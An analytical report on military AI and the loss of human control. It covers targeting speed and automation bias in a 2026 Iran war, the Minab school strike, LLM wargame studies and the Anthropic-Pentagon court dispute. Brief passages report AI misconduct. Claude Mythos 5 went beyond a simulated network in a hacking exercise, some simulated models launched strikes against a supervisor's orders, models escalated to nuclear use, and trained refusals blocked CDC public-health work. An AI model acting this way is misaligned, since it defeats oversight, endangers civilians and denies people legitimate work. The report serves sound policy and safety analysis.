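An army gains an advantage if it can strike targets before the enemy moves them. Once AI cuts the time needed to find a target, human review becomes the slowest step, and commanders have a reason to shorten it. They have a stronger reason if the enemy speeds up too. People may still approve every strike, but without enough time to understand it.

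The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how fast targeting has become. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven system, and 13,000 within about a month. One officer approving all of the first day's targets, working around the clock, would have had about 86 seconds for each to read the intelligence, study the images and look for a school or hospital nearby.

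Armies can of course use more than one reviewer:

| Reviewers at work at any moment | Time available per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 42 | 1 hour |

Keeping 42 reviewers at work around the clock takes about 125 people in eight-hour shifts, which a large military could provide. Planners may also have studied many of the first day's targets for months beforehand. The 86-second figure therefore measures the pace of the strikes, not the length of the reviews, which the Pentagon has not published. The pace matters more once a prepared list runs out and the military has to find new targets as fast as it strikes them.

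Suppose that a human reviews every proposed target before a strike, and that one target in a hundred is wrong. A list of 13,000 targets would then contain 130 mistakes. Careful reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes would miss 13, while hurried reviewers who catch 20% would miss 104.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

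The speed of military AI on its own leads mainly to accidents and escalation. If two armies' AI systems reacted to each other, a border incident could become a battle before any officer understood what had started it. Strictly speaking, humans would have lost control only while nobody could stop the systems, which would not be long because they would soon run out of ammunition. But a few minutes might be enough to start a nuclear war, which would be irreversible even if every AI system had obeyed its orders.

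Commanders could limit the number of targets each reviewer may approve in an hour. They could also reserve the fastest procedures for cases that need them, such as shooting down an incoming missile. A strike on a building can usually wait an extra hour for checking, because the building will not move. Armies could also build automatic pauses into their systems, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. However, each army would worry that the enemy might not pause.

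### Reliance

When a system is usually right, people tend to accept its suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Reviewers notice that their checks seldom change anything, so they check less and gradually lose the skill. The army then retires the older tools because hardly anyone uses them, which leaves reviewers with nothing to compare a recommendation against. A more accurate system can make this worse, because people who see one error in a thousand recommendations are less alert than people who see one in ten.

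The US military shows signs of the later steps. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The military apparently did not require high accuracy before adopting it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 data that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures predate the models Maven used in Iran, so they are weak evidence of its present accuracy.

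There is also evidence against dependence. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). If he is right, the armed forces can do without any particular model. But Palantir sells the platform that the models plug into, and the Pentagon kept that platform. Replacing one model with another also does not show that staff could work without AI models altogether.

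Reliance leads to gradual loss of control more directly than the other three mechanisms do, but only if the AI's recommendations later diverge from the commanders' aims.

Armies can test how much their staff rely on AI. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could likewise plant faulty AI recommendations, count how many its reviewers reject, and cancel the rest before any strike. Regular exercises with the AI switched off would show whether the staff still know how to do the work.

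### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian officials and state media have given totals of 175 to 182. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base.

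In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error was the probable cause.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts a July CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had contained repeated alerts to reverify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed the alerts for "expediency". An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

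Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven. These reports of use in the campaign do not show what either system contributed to this strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

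The published evidence best fits ordinary error. Officers used old data and skipped a check, as armies did long before they had AI. Over-reliance would mean that someone trusted an AI recommendation they would otherwise have verified, and no public account describes this. In the most detailed account, people did nearly the opposite and ignored a computer's warning. However, the officials who allege over-reliance may know things that reporters do not. The word "expediency" also suggests that the pace of the campaign mattered, and AI helped to set that pace.

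No published evidence suggests that humans lost control in the strict sense. The missiles went where officers sent them, and commanders could have stopped the campaign at any time. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know whether Maven proposed the building or took it from an older list, what dates and warnings the reviewers saw, how long they spent on the target, and what Claude produced about it.

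Approval alone does not meet a military's legal duties. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the US military had to take all feasible precautions against civilian harm, even if nobody meant to hit a school, and clearly failed to do so.

### Access

A model that only answers questions can do harm only through the people who read its answers. To save time, an army may connect it to live intelligence, then let it direct sensors, and later let it operate inside computer networks. Each connection makes the model more useful but also increases the damage it could do before anyone noticed a problem. Withdrawing a permission interrupts work that depends on it, so permissions tend to accumulate. Armed forces may also ask for models that refuse less often, which weakens another safeguard against harm.

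According to public accounts of the Iran war, officers still ordered the strikes, so Maven influenced the use of weapons but did not control them. Cyber operations may need more delegation, because an agent inside a foreign network may have to act before it can report back. A hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute showed the danger of such delegation on a small scale when Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network.

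Some weapons already operate without any link to their users. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes Russian drones, guided entirely by AI, that flew towards fuel canisters near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. One miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three of them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

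The drone missed the target its operators intended, and they could not have recalled it. But the explosion ended the event, so it was an accident rather than a lasting loss of control. A system that could rearm itself, find new targets or copy its software to other machines would be much harder to contain.

Access matters most for sudden loss of control, because a model cannot escape its operators without some connection to the outside. It would also need a goal that conflicted with theirs and enough skill to hide or resist correction. There is no public evidence of such an escape on a military network.

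The best protection is a barrier that the model cannot remove, such as a separate network, a permission that expires after each task, or a physical switch. The United States has used such barriers on nuclear weapons. From the 1960s it fitted many of them with locks that open only with a code from higher command. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that for years the air force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, the air force gave up a technically sound safeguard because it feared being too slow.

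### Secrecy

Armed forces have good reason to hide how their systems work, since an enemy who knew a system's weaknesses would exploit them. But because the same secrecy hides failures, the company that built a model may not learn that the model failed. The company then cannot correct the fault, and other users may repeat the mistake. Legislators and researchers may also underestimate the danger, because they judge it from the few incidents that become public.

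The aftermath of the Minab strike shows how slowly information can emerge. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school site. More than 120 days later, the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor released the investigation. Egypt Independent reported that Central Command had received the independent investigation's findings in April but wanted to examine the failures further. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike.

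Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role shows that a model's supplier can know as little as the public about how the model is used. By contrast, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic both published accounts of the hacking exercise, so other laboratories could change their tests.

Despite the delay in publishing, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures by September and was using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The military can correct its mistakes in private if someone has the staff and authority to insist on it. But the Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

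Secrecy makes the other mechanisms more dangerous, though it does not cause a loss of control by itself. It allows faults to persist until a system has more access and its users depend on it more. An independent body with security clearance could reduce the problem without publishing operational details. It could receive reports of every serious failure, give the developer the information it needs, and warn other users.

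### Nuclear command and the "dead hand"

Nuclear forces combine all four mechanisms. A leader warned of an attack may have only minutes to respond, and the warning comes from machines that few people can check. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. His review was a real check on the system because he had his own idea of what an attack would look like and was willing to disbelieve the computer.

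The Soviet Union nevertheless automated part of its command system. Perimeter, known in the West as the "dead hand", was meant to ensure retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communications with the leadership failed, officers in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the one that entered service in 1985 still relied on the officers to launch the rockets.

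Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, could make a hasty decision less likely. A leader who doubted a warning could wait, since retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true. But with a fully automatic version, a sensor fault would have started a war that nobody could stop, and humans would effectively have lost control even without advanced AI.

The dead hand also shows why a state might give up control on purpose. An enemy may doubt that a leader would carry out a suicidal threat, and automating the response removes the leader's chance to back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. Better engineering would not remove this motive for rivals to give up control. However, such a threat works only if the enemy knows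 about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system added the risks of automation without deterring anyone.

The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions about nuclear weapons. The promise about informing decisions matters most for current AI, because a president could keep the sole right to decide while relying only on AI's account of the crisis.

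### Simulated crises

An early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), which Fujimoto and Benz describe, tested how language models behave when they play leaders in a conflict. Five models made military and foreign policy decisions for simulated countries, with options from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model worked out the consequences. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options.

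Payne used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

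At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concession options. After nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of simulated accidents and once because Gemini deliberately chose it.

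GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from 0 to 75 percent. Testing the model only without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained than it was under time pressure. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

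The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model's escalation partly reflected good play. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. No humans played for comparison, so the 95 percent figure does not show that models are more aggressive than people would be under the same rules.

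Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test first released in February 2026, used many more situations but only one decision in each. They turned entries in a database of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios with the structure of simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. The 15 models chose the action that was best for both sides together 61 percent of the time, and failed to do so 39 percent of the time. The results varied widely:

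| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 61% |

A "failure" in the prisoner's dilemma may still be sound advice to a government that cares only about its own position. Failures in the stag hunt are more worrying because mutual cooperation is best for each side in that game. Changes to the games improved results by up to 31 percent, with mediation working best. The advice an army gets could therefore depend on which supplier it chooses and how it sets up the decision.

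### How far role-play predicts conduct

As Payne says, nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In the field, a model would more likely rank options for an officer, who could reject them. Games also lack real consequences, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in only 0.34 percent of samples, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

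The two newer experiments do not give a consistent picture of how any model behaves. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games, yet it chose the cooperative action in only 31 percent of Cobben and colleagues' stag hunts. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games in Payne's experiment, while the newer Claude 4.5 Opus was the most cooperative model in Cobben and colleagues' experiment. The difference may come from the model version, the rules or the task.

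For that reason, the percentages are poor forecasts of how often a military model would recommend escalation. The sensitivity to context is a more useful finding. A model that passes a calm laboratory test may behave differently when it faces a deadline and is losing, as often happens in war. An army also cannot assume that a model will become careful once it knows the situation is real, since Claude Mythos 5 did not do so in the AI Security Institute's replays.

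None of these role-plays shows a model escaping control. A model that follows its instructions and recommends a nuclear strike is giving dangerous advice, but its operators can ignore that advice. Xu and colleagues' simulations, in which some models launched strikes against a supervisor's orders, come closer to the strict definition of loss of control. The real danger would still depend on whether an army had given the model access to the weapons.

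### Whether AI could improve military judgement

People make terrible mistakes in war without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. AI could prevent some mistakes of this kind, because a program can compare every target on a long list with recent images without getting tired. If the account of the Minab alerts is correct, the military already had software that could have helped, but no rule stopped officers from bypassing it.

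In a crisis, AI might also give leaders more time to think. A president might have 15 minutes to respond to a warning, ten of which analysts need to interpret the data. If AI cut their work to two minutes, the president would have 13 minutes to decide instead of five. A model could also suggest innocent explanations for a rival's behaviour. In one of Payne's games, Claude identified the possibility that each side was mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it reduced the pressure. In another, it described the danger of a spiral but escalated anyway. In both cases, a leader could benefit from the model's analysis if they did not simply follow its recommendation.

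There is less evidence that these benefits appear in practice. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which increased. The software may not have caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes also affect civilian harm. Leaders could also lose the extra minutes in a crisis if they used faster analysis to strike sooner.

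Defenders of military use can also point out that armies have long experience of controlling armed people who think for themselves. Armies have written orders, a clear chain of command, rehearsals, inspections and investigations, and many AI companies have weaker versions of these or none at all. Most of these methods carry over to AI, since an army can restrict a model's permissions, record its actions and withdraw it after a failure. However, armies also punish soldiers who ignore orders, and that method does not carry over. Ordinary weapons testing is also better at finding frequent faults than rare ones or ones that a model conceals.

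Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could make this kind of error happen faster. Lewis thinks checking the result of a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. Militaries could ask their suppliers for tools that help prevent civilian harm, but he says they rarely do.

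## Who decides how armed forces may use a company's model

Limits on how an armed force may use a frontier model come from four sources. Legislatures pass laws, defence ministries adopt their own policies, suppliers write contracts that restrict what the customer may do with the model, and developers train models to refuse certain requests.

| Source of the limit | Who can change it | Who can see whether users keep to it |
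|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature, though courts interpret it | Courts, inspectors and legislators, if the facts reach them |
| Government policy | The official who issued it, or a successor | Mostly the ministry itself |
| Contract terms | Supplier and customer together | The customer, and the supplier only if it has access |
| Trained refusals | Whoever can retrain the model, usually the developer | Anyone who can test the model, but only for the requests they try |

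In the United States, the Constitution and several statutes restrict spying on Americans, while the limits on autonomous weapons come mainly from policy. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

Trained refusals work even on a secret network that no outsider can inspect, but they can also block legitimate work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes an example. In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then had to change the arrangement so that the agency could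 do its work.

A customer can also break its contract without the model refusing any request. Claude Gov, the military version, has a tool that scores prompts for risk, but the tool cannot block them and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

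### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

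The Pentagon had worked under these two restrictions without treating them as a security risk. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

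Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, argued about the clause by email from December to early March. The emails became public at the end of June through one of the resulting lawsuits. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) interprets them as an argument over who decides how the US military uses frontier AI.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to mass surveillance partly because he thought Claude could be unreliable there too, and might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

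Michael believed that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. In a declaration to the court, he said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, denied under oath that the company had ever sought to approve operations. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* quotes wording she says Anthropic offered, which disclaimed any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company that grants exceptions to its own rules will sometimes be deciding about an operation, even if it never wanted that role.

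Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises media reports in the court record that link the complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

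### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products could expose its systems to sabotage or spying. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

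Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to make the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

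Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed.

### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order to federal agencies. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation, so the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private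 company" against judicial interference with military AI supplies during a war.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, finding for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and misapplied the law. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once deployed. The government's lawyers did not rebut this, and argued instead that they could not trust the company to protect the integrity of future models.

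The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the second designation by two votes to one. Part of the explanation is that the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently:

| | Lin's case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest description of the threat | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a system |
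| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that only its conduct mattered. He answered the evidence about deployed models by pointing out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon would need new versions because it could not rely on AI "trapped in amber". Katsas took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

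Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs that precede it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, that does not cover a contractor openly enforcing the terms of its contract. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the government can now use a law against espionage to pressure its suppliers.

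The difference between the two laws explains only part of the courts' disagreement. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that officials excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term they considered essential.

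Further rulings are likely in both cases. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, which was still in effect on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

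### Withdrawal from the Pentagon and reported use by the NSA

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven targeting system had switched months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Palantir's chief technology officer said in October that the replacement was complete.

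The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, seems instead to have begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong abilities in cyber operations. In her August ruling, Lin cited April news reports that the NSA had begun deploying it. There is little public evidence about how much the NSA used the model, or for how long.

Lin thought the government's continuing interest in Mythos was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Another explanation is that officials did distrust Anthropic but wanted the capability enough to accept the risk. An agency looking for software flaws also has less to lose if a model stops working than a commander in battle does. Under either explanation, the model's usefulness gave the government a reason to make an exception.

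### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's basic demand, though their terms apparently differed. OpenAI published parts of its agreement, which permits use of the model for all lawful purposes but bars the Pentagon from letting it direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. An amendment a few days later ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve employees with security clearances.

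The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let its model be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the model is not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Press reports in February said that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work, and those reports mentioned no exceptions.

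| Company | Uses permitted | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the terms it proposed) | Most military uses | Prohibited if fully autonomous | Mass surveillance prohibited |
| OpenAI | All lawful uses | Human control where law or policy requires it | Intentional surveillance of Americans prohibited |
| Google, as reported | All lawful uses | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | Mass surveillance not intended |
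| xAI, as reported | All lawful uses | No separate limit reported | No separate limit reported |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms on weapons differ more than they appear to. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed the same if the Pentagon had relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's restriction refers to existing policy, so it could weaken along with that policy unless the contract fixes the policy as it stood on the day of signing. However, because of its staff and safety systems, OpenAI might know more about how the military uses its models than Anthropic ever did. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was describing a competitor that had just won the business his company lost. Outsiders cannot tell how well the protections work without seeing them in operation.

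### The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that a supplier's restrictions transfer part of a military decision to a company that is not accountable to voters. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not a company's chief executive. Supporters also argue that the law already prohibits serious abuses, so a company that wants further limits is only adding its own preferences.

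The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, defended the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute says that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A commander planning an attack needs to know that the software will work, regardless of why it might fail.

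The first premise is sound, but the second depends on whether the Pentagon has other suppliers. If it can buy a comparable model elsewhere, a refusal causes delay and expense, but the Pentagon still makes the decision. A refusal by the only adequate supplier is much closer to a veto. Michael himself said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Even if the Pentagon is right to insist on its terms, that is a better reason to choose another supplier than to penalize the one that declined. Lin and the lawyers on both sides agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

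The third premise is the most vulnerable, because the government interprets the laws that are supposed to restrain it, often in secret. From 2006 the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk, with the approval of a court that met in secret. The public learned of the programme in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. For about nine years, the government would have counted that programme among "all lawful uses".

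### The case for a developer's right to refuse

Supporters of Anthropic argue that developers should be able to withhold a model from a job they believe it cannot do safely, as an engineer may refuse to certify a bridge. Developers have trained and tested the model, so they know many of the ways it fails. Amodei made this argument in a January email, writing that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of its models and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

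This argument is fairly strong for autonomous weapons. The military knows more about war than the developer does, but a language model may fail in ways unlike any weapon the military has tested. A refusal based on unreliability should end once the model is reliable enough, but the developer would also be judging what "enough" means. An army might reasonably accept a higher error rate when shooting down missiles than when bombing a city, and the developer has no special knowledge of that trade-off.

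Technical knowledge does much less to justify refusing mass surveillance. A model might competently assemble profiles of millions of people from records that an agency had lawfully bought. Whether a government should do so is a question about liberty, and AI engineers are no more expert on that than anyone else. Anthropic can still defend its refusal by arguing that nobody has to sell a product for a purpose they consider wrong. But a company with bad values has the same freedom, and that freedom becomes harder to defend as the company's product becomes harder to replace.

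### The case for legislation

A third group wants legislatures to decide. A statute binds every supplier and every defence secretary, so a careful company does not lose business to a less careful one. Legislators are also accountable to voters, which addresses the main complaint about corporate restrictions. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would put limits on lethal autonomy and domestic surveillance into law.

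Legislatures can control how armed forces use a company's model only if they write clear rules before the technology outgrows them and someone checks that armed forces obey. The Anthropic cases suggest that writing such rules is hard. Congress wrote both supply-chain laws before any army used a language model, and three appellate judges disagreed about what "manipulate" meant in one of them. Checking is also difficult because most of the relevant use is classified. Enforcing a law would require inspectors with access to the systems, and a legislature that fears its country will fall behind a rival may be reluctant to impose either rules or inspections.

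The three positions are largely compatible. A legislature could set the outer limits, the government could decide freely within them, and a supplier could decline work it considered unsafe. They conflict when the law permits a use, the military considers it vital, and the only company with a good enough model refuses. The government must then either compel the company or do without the model. How often this happens depends largely on how close the leading models are in capability, and the Pentagon's use of several suppliers makes it less likely.

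### How the dispute affects the risk of losing control

Neither of the uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, is itself a loss of control. Mass surveillance with an obedient model is misuse and is only weakly connected to loss of control. An autonomous weapon may do exactly what its commanders want, but full autonomy removes the person who might notice if the system departed from its orders, and permits the system to act in the meantime.

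Anthropic's restriction kept only its own models out of that role, and only while the contract lasted. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude with models from suppliers that accept all lawful uses, so Pentagon policy now matters more than Anthropic's terms. A single supplier can slow the delegation of lethal decisions only if its competitors insist on similar limits or its model is much better than theirs.

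The dispute also showed that Anthropic could not switch off a failing model once the military had deployed it. If the company had discovered a dangerous fault in the commercial version of Claude and suspected that the military version shared it, it could have warned the Pentagon and offered a replacement, but officials would have had to believe the warning and act on it. That is harder when they suspect the company of looking for a pretext to interfere.

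Letting the supplier shut a model off remotely would solve this problem but create others. An enemy might steal access to the shutdown control, and a commander could not be sure the model would keep working. A better arrangement would give the power to stop a model to a military authority outside the unit that uses it, and require the supplier to report faults directly to that authority. The Pentagon could then keep operational control without leaving every decision about a suspect model to the people who need it for their work.

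The slow withdrawal of Claude suggests how hard it can be to stop using a model. Hegseth had formally determined that using Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, yet about a tenth of the classified work still ran on it some 190 days after the removal order. This was a planned migration, and in an emergency the Pentagon could presumably have cut Claude off much sooner and accepted the disruption. But control depends partly on how much disruption the people responsible can accept. During a war, they might keep a suspect model running for weeks because they had no replacement ready.

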